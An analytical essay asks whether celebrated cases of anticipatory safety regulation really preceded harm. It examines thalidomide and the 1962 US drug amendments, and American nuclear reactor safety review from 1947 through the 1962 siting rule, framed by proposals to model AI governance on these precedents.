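# Whether Celebrated Cases of Safety Regulation Before Disaster Really Came Before Harm

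## The claim that some technologies were regulated before disaster, and how to test it

Most of the laws, guidelines and treaties that governments and professions use to keep activities from harming people or their surroundings came after accidents. But people cite the early controls on nuclear reactors, genetic engineering and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer as proof that a society can act on a danger before anyone gets hurt. An anticipatory rule is one adopted before the harm it is meant to prevent has occurred in the activity it governs. Whether the celebrated examples fit this definition has become a practical question as well as a historical one, because several influential people want institutions for artificial intelligence (AI) modelled on them.

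In the more familiar account, regulation follows disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, dissolved an antibacterial drug called sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, and sold the result as a liquid medicine. The medicine killed 105 people, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Scholars have described so many such cases that *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 act, calls the link between new statutes and crises, tragedies or scandals "a commonplace assertion". Its examples range from Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which helped the passage of the 1906 food and drug law, to the gas leak at Bhopal in India. In each, a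 dramatic event shows the public the harm an unchecked market can do, and the outcry pushes elected officials to legislate.

Political scientists call such an occurrence a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful and widely reported event that puts a problem on the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland made it precise enough to study in *After Disaster*, which examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes Birkland's definition as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals that such harm is possible, and that policy makers and the public learn of at virtually the same moment. Birkland called these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will change anything. The grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez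 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while school shootings repeatedly draw attention but seldom change the law. *During Disaster* also reports research in which single events tended not to open the way for new policy, while accumulated experience did.

Even the 1938 act fits the pattern less neatly than textbooks suggest. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), denies that catastrophe gave rise to American drug law. According to a review of his book in the magazine Asterisk, the FDA had sought the power to approve drugs for some time before the 1937 poisonings, which newspapers gave limited coverage, partly because most of the victims were African-American men. Congress became sympathetic later, after an official report described the death of a young white girl. On this account, the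 deaths alone did little to build support for the law.

### Who holds that some dangers were caught in time

The rival claim, that regulators reached certain technologies early enough, appears in documents with different purposes. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. In 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, biologists agreed on safeguards for recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms). Vermeer writes that this conference and the research pause before it are "widely viewed as examples of successful technology governance". He also lists "unequivocal successes" in the nuclear field: no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, only ten have ever built or acquired one, and civilian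 nuclear power still spread.

Vermeer chose these technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing their governance as a model for AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had called for a pause on some AI research that resembled the biologists' pause. Vermeer thinks an atomic-agency model might suit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, if states come to agree on the risks. He doubts that a pause can work without such agreement, but adds that an incident that made the public "starkly aware" of catastrophic risk, in effect a focusing event, might change the outcome. His account of why people fear nuclear technology starts with Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which makes it a questionable precedent for acting before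 harm.

*The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, in the Harvard International Review, uses the same history in a shorter and more openly persuasive way. It presents the conference as a precedent for acting on AI while there is still time to shape it, and favours "speed bumps" over a complete halt. It also concedes that many of the feared genetic horrors turned out to be exaggerated, and that the scientists restrained themselves partly to keep Congress from legislating.

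*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, makes a theoretical argument against the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, society can still change its course but does not know enough about the harms to choose how. Later the harms are plain, but too many people have a stake in carrying on. If that were always so, no anticipatory rule could be any good. The article counts civilian nuclear power and early recombinant DNA research among the successes that refute the extreme form of the dilemma, though it allows that everyone may simply have been lucky with recombinant DNA. It places ozone, the third case on the popular list, among the difficult cases, in which scientists discovered how a product did damage when industry was already using it on a large scale.

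The nuclear successes that Vermeer praises concern weapons, while those in the law review article concern how few people reactor accidents have killed. Both are judgments about outcomes. A good safety record after a rule is very weak evidence of whether anyone had been hurt before it, or of what its makers had in mind.

### What "before harm" can mean

A regulation can come "before harm" in several senses. Suppose a city bans a new industrial solvent in March. If no worker has ever fallen ill from it, the ban came before any direct harm. If two workers died in January and only their doctors knew, the ban came before a public disaster, which is a weaker achievement. If twenty died and every newspaper reported it, but only one factory in a thousand was using the solvent, the ban came before large-scale harm. If everyone looked healthy in March but tumours appeared ten years later, the ban came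 before anyone noticed the harm.

*Direct harm* is death, injury or damage that the regulated activity itself causes, as when Massengill's medicine killed patients. *Undetected harm* is already under way when the rule-makers act, but nobody has yet observed it. The law review article gives an example. Rachel Carson warned in the early 1960s that certain organic chemicals build up in animals' bodies, and people debated controls on that basis. Some of the same chemicals were also interfering with hormones at much lower concentrations, but Theo Colborn and her colleagues did not identify that mechanism until the 1990s.

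A *near miss* is an event in the regulated activity that exposes the danger without causing serious harm, such as an aircraft landing safely after a failure that could have killed its passengers. Civil aviation tracks near misses carefully.

*Borrowed harm* is harm from a different activity that rule-makers use as a reason to act or as a measure of the danger. For example, a health ministry might restrict electronic cigarettes before any user has fallen ill, on the ground that smoked tobacco kills. A *borrowed standard* is a limit, classification or institution taken from a field where people created it after harm. Vermeer recounts that for about two decades the United States classed strong encryption products as munitions, which put software under export controls made for weapons.

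Regulators can borrow safety standards from an earlier technology even when they don't need its harms to justify acting. The acne medicine isotretinoin was itself found to cause severe birth defects, but the FDA still based its response on the system of registration and pregnancy tests that it had devised with a manufacturer for an older drug, thalidomide.

The distinction between "direct" and "borrowed" cases depends on where one activity stops and another starts. National borders are a poor dividing line. If a drug injures people in one country and another country then restricts it, the harm is direct, even though it happened abroad. Separating kinds of activity is harder, and a critic can fairly object that almost any rule could be called "borrowed" if one searches widely enough for an earlier harm.

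### Four tests and the evidence for them

Four questions, put to every case in the same form, make it harder to choose the convenient meaning.

1. Sequence: what came first? This needs dates for the first exposure, the first injury, the first report of the injury, and the drafting and adoption of the rule. Medical research done decades later can change the answer, because undetected harm leaves no trace in the newspapers of its time.

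2. Record: what did the authors cite? The evidence is what they wrote and said while the rule was in the making, in letters, hearings, minutes and preambles. Anniversary speeches are weaker evidence. Contemporary statements need some care as well, since politicians cite whatever they expect to persuade.

3. Content: where did the rule's provisions come from? One compares the final text, clause by clause, with earlier drafts and with rules in other fields. It also helps to ask whether a given clause would have prevented the harm that supposedly inspired it.

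4. Counterfactual: would the rule have come anyway? Useful signs are the condition of the proposal just before the event, and the behaviour of comparable countries that had no such event. The answer is always an estimate.

The tests can be tried on a law that most people would place without hesitation among the reactions to disaster.

### Thalidomide and the American drug law of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal sold from the late 1950s. Doctors in dozens of countries recommended it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it stopped the limbs of their unborn children from growing properly. More than 10,000 babies worldwide had birth defects as a result, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In the United States, Merrell applied in 1960 to market the drug as Kevadon. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical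 officer who handled the application, found the safety data inadequate, kept asking for more, and never approved it. On 10 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments of 1962, also called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, told Grünenthal of his suspicions about thalidomide on 15 November 1961 and announced them at a medical meeting five days later. By March 1962 many countries had banned the drug. The American law came almost eleven months after Lenz's warning, and longer after the first injuries. But thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, and Margaret Hamburg, who headed the FDA when she wrote *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*, said there that the country "was spared that tragedy".

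Merrell had supplied thalidomide to American doctors for trials, which the law then left almost unregulated. According to Tantibanchachai, more than 2.5 million tablets went to over 1,200 physicians, who passed them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 of those women reported babies with deformities. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* also reports 17 such births, and adds that the FDA had not known of the distribution. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank hostile to most regulation, puts the number of American victims at 12. By either count, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments came after direct harm in the United States, some of it undetected while Congress was working on the bill.

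The reasons given for the drug bill changed between April and August 1962. When Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, his complaints concerned high prices and misleading advertising. On 10 April 1962, nearly five months after Lenz's announcement, Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing*, asked the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee for early passage of Kefauver's bill. He cited 28 months of investigation and hearings and the FDA's long experience, but did not mention thalidomide. On 1 August, Kennedy opened *The President's News Conference* (1962) with "recent events in this country and abroad" involving the drug. He praised Kelsey, spoke of the tragedy in German families, and complained that the version of the bill the committee had reported on 19 July did not go far enough. Two days later he sent the committee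 strengthening amendments with his *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1962). The August documents alone would make the law look like a response to thalidomide, although Kennedy had asked for the bill in April without mentioning the drug.

The text of the law also has mixed origins. In April, Kennedy was already backing provisions on the reliability and effectiveness of drugs, factory controls, reports of adverse effects, and a power to withdraw approval where there was substantial doubt about a drug's safety or efficacy. The law's best-known requirement, proof of effectiveness, was therefore proposed before the scandal. The Cato Institute article is right that thalidomide worked well as a sedative but was unsafe, and that the FDA had been able to refuse unsafe drugs since 1938. The article also cites two drug researchers who believe that even the new rules would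 not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the strain of rodent needed to reveal the defect was not in common use.

But the article goes too far in concluding that the bill had almost nothing to do with the tragedy. American women received thalidomide through loosely supervised trials, and a good deal of the final law dealt with trials. In October 1962, Time's *Medicine* reported that drug makers now had to submit evidence of adequate tests on animals, including pregnant ones, before testing a drug on people. Companies also had to file detailed plans of their studies, investigators had to record who received the drug, and patients had to give informed consent. The old rules didn't require doctors to keep such records, which helps to explain why nearly 200 FDA staff were still hunting for leftover tablets on the day of Kennedy's news conference. The FDA's account confirms that its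 officials drafted some provisions specifically to prevent another thalidomide. Kefauver had begun with provisions meant to increase price competition, but Congress removed most of them, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases.

Accounts differ on how much the law owed to the thalidomide scandal. Time's reporter thought it obvious that the national shock had carried the reform, rather than Kefauver's three-year investigation. Kefauver himself later said that his bill had been losing momentum. Carpenter's history gives the investigators more credit. In his account, as summarised in the Asterisk review, the FDA had already helped to draft the reforms, and the newspaper article that made Kelsey a heroine that July came from a deliberate leak by Kefauver's own subcommittee, timed to rescue the bill.

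The two accounts are more compatible than they sound, since the scandal and the people who publicised it depended on each other. The April letter suggests that a weaker law could have passed without thalidomide, though it is unclear how long that would have taken. The unanimous vote in both houses and the stricter rules on trials seem much less likely without it. The letter is also hard to reconcile with the Cato Institute article's statement that Kennedy at first opposed the bill.

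The 1962 drug law was passed before thalidomide reached American pharmacies but after the drug had injured American children. Its best-known clause was older than the scandal, while others responded directly to it. An FDA history page describes the law as part of a "trend toward preventive lawmaking" and then credits a drug tragedy in Europe with focusing attention on it. Both descriptions are accurate, since the first fits the order of events in American shops and the second fits the politics of passing the bill.

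It is hard to say whether a rule came before harm, partly because a rule has several dates. It is drafted, revised and adopted at different times, and harm may occur or come to light at any point in between. Where the rule's content came from is a separate question. A solvent ban could be adopted before any worker fell ill, yet take all its exposure limits from records of deaths and injuries in an older trade. The ban would be anticipatory in its timing, but its content would be based on harm that other people had already suffered.

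## Nuclear reactor safety rules, 1946 to 1962

Nuclear reactors are a better example of acting before harm than nuclear weapons, which had destroyed two cities before anyone wrote a rule about them. A reactor splits uranium or plutonium atoms in a controlled chain reaction, either to produce heat or to make plutonium for bombs. The fragments of the split atoms, called fission products, are intensely radioactive, and their escape is the main danger to people living nearby. Until the mid-1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the American bomb programme after the war, owned every reactor in the country. From 1947 it had a committee of scientists look for ways each reactor might fail.

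Mazuzan and Walker (1984) claim in *Controlling the Atom*, the official history of American nuclear regulation up to 1962, that this committee was the first in any major industrial development to try to foresee accidents and take steps to prevent them. Other industries had improved by trial and error, but Edward Teller, the physicist who chaired the committee, said that in reactor safety "the trials had to be on paper". He explained that a mistake in manufacturing a car might kill up to ten people and a mistake in planning an aeroplane's safety devices might kill 150, but a reactor that released its contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city.

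Proving that no industry had done this before would require a survey of other industries, and the book covers only one. The narrower claim, that the committee set out to prevent accidents that had not yet happened, is easier to check.

### Trials on paper

The AEC created the Reactor Safeguard Committee in June 1947, and Teller chaired it for six years. The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and add equipment that would make it impossible. Its members then tried to think of something worse. If they came up with a plausible mishap beyond those the designers had discussed, they judged the analysis inadequate. If they could not, they advised the AEC that the reactor would be safe enough.

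The first engineer on the committee would not accept this. He told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience, and that the government's reactors were too new for anyone to have any. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. His objection is good evidence for Mazuzan and Walker's claim, because it shows how strange the method looked to a practising engineer of the time. Teller's friends in reactor development were no more enthusiastic and called the group the Committee for Reactor Prevention. But the committee could only advise, and the AEC kept for itself any decision that weighed safety against the rest of its programme.

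By 1951 the AEC had formalized the exercise as the hazards summary report, which a contractor normally had to submit before the agency decided whether to build at a given site. The contractor described the reactor, the operating plan and the safety mechanisms, and listed every known dangerous feature together with the experiments, calculations and assumptions used to assess it. The report also had to estimate how much radioactive material a failure would release and what damage would follow. It described the site's weather, the likely drainage of liquids after a major accident, the effects of earthquakes of various strengths, and the distribution of people and vital industries within the possible hazard radius.

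The committee also had to decide how far away people should live. The early government reactors had no containment building, the airtight shell that surrounds most later ones, so distance was the main protection. By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for the radius of an exclusion area, which the reactor's operator would control:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

The formula assumed an accident in which half of the fission products escaped in a cloud. The committee allowed for weather and evacuation time, and drew the boundary where a person would receive 300 roentgens (a unit of exposure to X-rays or gamma rays) over the whole body. Mazuzan and Walker call this an extremely severe dose, and the formula as a whole extremely conservative. The radius grew with the square root of the reactor's power, from one mile at 10,000 kilowatts to five miles at 250,000 kilowatts.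 A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, which needs roughly three times as much heat, would require a radius of about 17 miles. The committee also defined a "hazard area" beyond the boundary, where people could live but where it wanted no large town or important industry. It gave no formula for the outer edge of that area because weather, terrain and water made the danger different in each direction.

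### The injuries behind the numbers

The accident in that calculation was hypothetical, but people already knew what radiation does to the body because it had been injuring people for half a century. Mazuzan and Walker record most of the events below. The last column classifies each event from the point of view of someone writing reactor rules.

| Date | Event | Harm | For reactor rules |
|---|---|---|---|
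| From the late 1890s | Work with X-rays | Burns, hair loss, cancer | Borrowed harm |
| 1920s and 1930s | Radium dial painting, radium medicines | Cancer and other fatal illness | Borrowed harm |
| August 1945 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | More than 100,000 deaths | Borrowed harm |
| August 1945, May 1946 | Accidental chain reactions at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory | Two researchers killed | Borrowed harm, from closely related work |
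| December 1952 | NRX research reactor, Canada | Damaged core, contaminated building, no deaths | Near miss |
| March 1954 | Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon* | Crew burned and sick, one dead within six months | Borrowed harm |
| November 1955 | Experimental Breeder Reactor, Idaho | Damaged core | Near miss |
| October 1957 | Fire in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, England | Radioactive iodine over the countryside | Direct harm, largely undetected |
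| January 1961 | SL-1 test reactor, Idaho | Three men killed | Direct harm |

X-rays caused the first radiation injuries. Soon after Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, researchers reported hair loss, irritated skin and severe burns. The German Roentgen Society issued guidelines for shielding operators in 1913, and its British counterpart followed two years later. In 1934 an American committee of radiation experts went further and recommended numerical limits, a "tolerance dose" of 0.1 roentgen a day for the whole body and 5 for the fingers. The committee considered smaller exposures generally safe for an average person but acknowledged that the evidence was incomplete.

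Radium led to a second kind of limit, for radioactive material inside the body. In the 1920s doctors described the illnesses and deaths of workers who painted luminous watch dials and licked their brushes to a point. Other victims had taken radium as a tonic or received it from physicians for complaints ranging from acne to heart disease. Radium settles in bone, where no treatment can reach it. In 1941 the American experts advised that any worker with more than 0.1 microgram in the body should change jobs at once. They also recommended a maximum concentration in workplace air for radon, the gas that radium gives off.

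A year later the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb, began exposing far more people to radiation than X-ray and radium work ever had. Its Health Division adopted the 1934 limit for radiation from outside the body and aimed for no exposure at all from radioactive material inside the body. Mazuzan and Walker write that the division insisted on conservative standards because it was mindful of the severe injuries that ignorance about X-rays and radium had caused. The case closely fits the phrase "borrowed harm", because the division drew on those earlier injuries as its reason for caution and on existing limits for its standards.

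After the war the experts halved the external limit, from 0.1 roentgen a day to 0.3 roentgen per six-day week. They did so mainly because experiments on fruit flies had shown that even small doses could cause mutations that passed to offspring, and because they expected many more people to work with radiation, rather than because of new injuries. The change was partly anticipatory, since the evidence of genetic damage came from insects. The experts also replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose", to avoid suggesting that any amount was certain to be safe. In 1953 they added limits for a long list of radioactive isotopes, based on X-ray, gamma-ray and radium injuries, animal experiments and a little clinical experience. The AEC followed these recommendations when it wrote radiation regulations for private industry in the mid-1950s.

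Reactor engineers also borrowed from an older industry. Boiler explosions in the nineteenth century had led many American cities and states to pass conflicting laws, so the American Society of Mechanical Engineers adopted a code for boilers and pressure vessels in 1915. A reactor's core sits in a pressure vessel, so designers and AEC reviewers had what Mazuzan and Walker call "time-tested guidance" for that component. The society set up a committee on reactor vessels in 1955 and added a nuclear section to its code by 1963. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told Congress in 1956 that he hoped for similar codes for other nuclear equipment, which he did not have because other components lacked a record of failures like that of boilers.

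The two deaths at Los Alamos are harder to connect with reactor rules. They showed that a chain reaction could kill someone standing beside it, whereas Teller's committee worried chiefly about people miles away. In each case a researcher was handling material for bombs when it briefly became critical, meaning that a chain reaction began to sustain itself. The accidents did change practice at Los Alamos, where the laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand after the second death and moved them to remote control. Mazuzan and Walker mention the accidents as the worst exceptions to a remarkable wartime safety record.

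### What the bomb changed

The clearest reaction to disaster in this period is the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, but the danger it addressed was the spread of the bomb. The Act gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and the plants that made or used it. It also created a category of secret information called restricted data, required security investigations of everyone who worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) or its contractors, and severely limited cooperation with other countries. The main quarrel over the bill was whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. The physicist Leo Szilard had urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret in 1939, but the Act gave secrecy legal force. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes a law that stressed military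 uses and secrecy and mentioned peaceful benefits only in passing.

The Act affected reactor safety indirectly. The government owned every reactor, so Teller's committee was reviewing the AEC's own projects, and no private owner stood to lose money on a remote site.

Eight years later, fear of the bomb led Congress to reverse its policy. In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower described the horror of nuclear war and promised that the same force could become a great boon. Officials wanted to show that it could. They also feared that the Soviet Union might build civilian power reactors first and win over energy-hungry countries. Walker and Wellock give these as the main reasons for the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, along with a long-range need for new energy sources. They do not include a reactor accident among the reasons. The Act let private companies build and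 own reactors, and required the AEC to encourage them and to protect public health and safety.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to both promote the nuclear industry and restrain it. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would end the benefits of nuclear power before they began. People in the industry also knew that a serious accident could set them back by years. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress in 1954 that accidents might happen however careful everyone was. Congress prepared for that possibility in 1957 by passing the Price-Anderson Act, which provided insurance and government indemnity for a catastrophe before any power reactor had caused one.

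The *Lucky Dragon* matters more to the history of radiation limits than to that of reactor design. The committee had already been reviewing reactors for almost seven years when radioactive ash fell on the boat, 80 to 90 miles from the test. The public learned from the news that radiation could injure people far from an explosion. Mazuzan and Walker think the quarrel over fallout that followed had a major effect on the AEC's radiation standards for peaceful work.

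### Poison rather than explosion

McCullough, Mills and Teller were members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which the AEC had formed in 1953 by merging Teller's committee with another on reactor locations. In their 1955 paper, *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, they reported that there had so far been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences. They called it "exceedingly lucky" that a runaway reactor had not yet killed anyone, and warned that nobody could count on such luck for ever.

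Their reference list includes an article on decontaminating the Canadian reactor after its 1952 accident, and they advised designers to give reactor buildings smooth surfaces, perhaps of stainless steel, so that crews could clean them after an accident. That near miss seems to have led them to add practical advice to a method that was already five years old.

According to the paper, comparing a reactor to an atomic bomb is very misleading. The reason lies in how a runaway develops. In each generation of a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. Normally a small fraction of these arrive late, by seconds or more, which gives the controls time to work. If a reactor has so many surplus neutrons that it no longer needs the late ones, its power multiplies by about 2.7 in a time equal to the length of a generation divided by the surplus. With a generation of one thousandth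 of a second and a surplus of one per cent, that time is a tenth of a second. Seven such steps, or 0.7 seconds, raise the power a thousandfold.

No operator can react in 0.7 seconds, so the three men wanted automatic controls and reactors that lose power by themselves as they heat up. But a runaway on that timescale is much slower than a bomb. They thought that even in the fastest reactors, an accident might throw parts of the machine at a few metres per second, as in a car crash. They concluded that the runaway itself was no serious threat to people off the site.

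The threat was the fission products, for which they chose a different comparison. A reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat, enough for about 60,000 kilowatts of electricity, would still contain about 300 million curies of radioactivity one day after shutdown. A curie is roughly the activity of one gram of radium, so this was equivalent to about 300 tons of radium, while the 1941 limit for radium in a dial painter's body was a ten-millionth of a gram.

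A second calculation started from the weight of the fission products the reactor would produce in a year, about 100 kilograms, or 100 million milligrams. At a tolerable level of one ten-millionth of a milligram per cubic metre, that quantity could bring a million cubic kilometres of air up to the limit, equal to a layer one kilometre deep and 1,000 kilometres on each side. The figure measures how poisonous the contents were and doesn't predict the effects of an accident, since no accident would release everything and spread it so evenly.

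The fission products also made a second kind of accident possible, because they go on giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. The paper gives the remaining power as 0.07 × P × t^(−0.2), where P is the normal power and t is the number of seconds since shutdown. For the 250,000-kilowatt reactor, this is 17,500 kilowatts after one second and still about 1,800 after a day. If the pumps failed, the fuel could melt even after a correct shutdown. The paper suggested emergency cooling driven by gravity or natural circulation, and a gas-tight building to hold whatever escaped from the core.

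In a table for readers who knew nothing of radiation, the paper compared radioactive materials such as plutonium and strontium with industrial poisons such as beryllium, giving a tolerable level and a fatal dose for each. It concluded that radioactive poisons were so much more hazardous that they amounted to a new kind of problem. The limits for chemicals came from a textbook of industrial hygiene and a conference of government hygienists. Those for radioactive materials came from a National Bureau of Standards handbook, whose title matches the subject of the experts' list of 1953. The paper rejected the bomb as a model of a reactor accident, but took its fatal doses of radiation from *The Effects of Atomic Weapons*, a government handbook on bombs.

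The same paper contains the best evidence that the committee could foresee accidents. As an example of a chemical accident, it described an air-cooled graphite reactor in which overheated uranium melts, the uranium and graphite burn in the cooling air, and the exhaust carries radioactive material into the surroundings. Two years later a fire broke out in an air-cooled graphite reactor at Windscale and sent radioactive iodine up its chimney. Nobody died at the time, but later researchers estimated that the release had caused some cancers. The paper also warned that someone might withdraw control rods (which absorb neutrons and hold back the chain reaction) too quickly during start-up, which is roughly what happened at SL-1.

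### SL-1 and the siting rule of 1962

SL-1 was a small reactor at the AEC's test station near Arco, Idaho, where the armed forces trained people to run reactors. On the night of 3 January 1961, three servicemen were working on its control rods before a restart. The rods came out too fast, for reasons a long investigation never entirely settled, and caused a steam explosion. Two men died at once and the third within two hours, from head injuries, though the radiation in the building would have killed all three anyway.

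On 1 June 1962, seventeen months after the SL-1 accident, the AEC published its first rule on where companies could build power and test reactors, Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 100). The drafts indicate that SL-1 did not prompt the rule, although the dates alone suggest it did.

Electricity companies wanted reactors close to the cities that would buy the power, and containment buildings made such sites easier to defend than they had been in 1948. The AEC judged each site separately, but the commissioners grew uneasy about this practice in 1958, when they considered a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota. In its designers' hypothetical accident, a person who stayed at the boundary for eight hours would have received 4,800 rems to the thyroid gland. (The rem measures radiation dose, adjusted for the type of radiation. For gamma rays it is close to the roentgen.)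 The AEC proposed general criteria in May 1959 and withdrew them after industry objected. Then officials in Jamestown, New York, complained that the AEC had turned down their site under requirements that had not existed when talks began, and the congressional committee that oversaw the agency pressed for written guidance. By August 1960 Clifford Beck of the AEC staff had a new draft.

Beck's group began with what it called the maximum credible accident. Reactors would have to be hundreds of miles from any town if planners considered the worst conceivable accident, but could go anywhere if planners assumed that every safety device worked. For water-cooled reactors, the staff chose a middle case in which a large pipe breaks, the coolant escapes, the fuel melts, and about 16 per cent of the fission products reach the containment building, which holds but leaks 0.1 per cent of its contents each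 day. Someone at the edge of the exclusion area should then receive no more than 25 rems to the whole body, or 300 to the thyroid, in the first two hours.

The safeguards committee disliked putting numbers in a regulation. Silverman (1960) wrote to the AEC's chairman on its behalf on 13 December, three weeks before the SL-1 accident, in *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors*. He argued that nobody had yet reviewed the data well enough, and offered figures only as examples, including the 25 and 300 rems and the two-hour period. He also listed the principles that the rule later used as its objectives. In a credible accident, everyone off the site should have a reasonable chance of escaping serious injury, and even in the worst possible accident, the number of deaths should not be catastrophic.

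The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published the proposal five weeks after the SL-1 explosion. *AEC Issues Reactor Site Criteria Guides for Public Comment* (1961) gives the purpose as informing industry, state and local officials and the public about how the agency judged a site. The notice refers to the failed attempt of 1959 but does not mention SL-1. That omission alone proves little, because the agency had just lost three men and might have had reasons to keep quiet about them. But the proposal's doses and principles were the same as in December, before the explosion.

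The rule also dealt with a different danger from the one at SL-1, where the three men died inside the reactor building at a remote government station. No exclusion area would have saved them. The AEC's board of inquiry blamed the condition of the core and control system, and found that the agency had not made clear who was responsible for the reactor's safety. These problems required better maintenance and supervision. The agency took corrective measures, but according to Mazuzan and Walker it regarded such accidents as aberrations and saw no need to rethink its system.

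Others did try to make SL-1 a turning point. Two days after the accident, the union leader Walter Reuther said it proved labour's case against an experimental power reactor that a group of companies was building on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The safeguards committee had expressed reservations about that project in 1956, but the AEC had approved it anyway. In June 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the construction permit.

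During 1961 the AEC copied whole passages into the rule from a redraft by the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body. The redraft gave more weight to engineered safety features and less to distance. The AEC also moved the sample calculation out of the regulation and into a separate technical paper. If SL-1 had driven the rule, one would expect it to have become stricter instead.

Under the old formula, a 250,000-kilowatt reactor needed an exclusion radius of five miles. The sample table in the 1961 proposal gives radii of 0.21 miles for a 200-megawatt reactor and 0.24 miles for a 300-megawatt one, so a 250-megawatt reactor would need less than a quarter of a mile. The radius shrank by a factor of more than twenty, even though the permitted dose had fallen from 300 roentgens to 25 rems, because the assumed accident was much milder. The 1948 committee assumed that half the fission products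 would blow away in a cloud, while the 1961 staff assumed that the building would stay intact and leak slowly. The proposal also set a minimum distance to the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people, which for this reactor would be around five miles, roughly the same as the old exclusion radius.

*Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), the technical paper that accompanied the rule, explains that the whole-body limit of 25 rems matched the dose a radiation worker might receive once in a lifetime, in an emergency, without it counting towards his exposure record. The paper adds that the figure was meant only as a reference value for comparing sites, not as an acceptable dose for the public. The 25 rems came from the same line of expert committees as the limit of 1934, but the limit of 300 rems to the thyroid did not.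 The AEC's director of biology and medicine, Charles Dunham, told the safeguards committee in 1961 that there was no generally accepted figure for the thyroid, and Mazuzan and Walker call the number completely arbitrary. J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge National Laboratory pointed out that the expert bodies allowed workers six times as much iodine exposure to the thyroid as to the whole body, which would give 150 rems (6 × 25), but the AEC kept 300.

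DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged that they had also designed their method to produce distances generally consistent with existing practice. For the Dresden reactor in Illinois, which the AEC had approved years before, the calculation gave an exclusion distance of half a mile, the same distance the company already had. For Indian Point, north of New York City, it gave 0.48 miles against an actual 0.3, and the AEC accepted a double containment building as compensation. The 1962 rule mostly codified what its reviewers had already been doing, which went back to Teller's exercise of imagining accidents.

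### How far the claim of foresight holds

Review of reactor designs clearly came before harm. It began in 1947, five years before the Canadian near miss and more than thirteen before a reactor accident killed anyone in the United States. The siting rule came after the deaths at SL-1, but its main provisions predated them. Windscale came before both the rule and its drafts, and under a strict test it should count as earlier harm, even though it happened in England.

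Whether reactor rules came before harm depends partly on how the regulated activity is defined. If it is exposing people to radiation, then X-ray workers and dial painters were direct victims, and reactor rules only extended protections that arrived after a generation of injuries. This is a fair account of the dose limits, but it fits the committee's work badly, because nothing in an X-ray clinic resembles a chain reaction that multiplies a thousandfold in under a second, or fuel that melts after the reactor is shut down. Teller and his colleagues worked out these hazards from physics, and they said they did so because they had no accidents to learn from.

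The rules drew on both foresight and past harm. The committee imagined the accident, but it relied on earlier X-ray and radium injuries to judge the effects. Without those injuries, the reviewers could still have described a meltdown, but they would have had a much weaker basis for saying how much radiation was too much. Foresight was also little help in estimating how likely a major accident was. DiNunno and colleagues quote a 1957 AEC study in which some experts refused to give a probability because they thought the number would be meaningless, though all agreed that the probability was exceedingly small.

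Evidence of harm from other settings did not automatically protect people either. Mazuzan and Walker judge the industry's safety record good except for uranium miners, whom the government failed to protect adequately. Miners breathed radon, for which experts had recommended a workplace limit in 1941, but at least one AEC commissioner doubted that the agency had the authority to regulate the mines.

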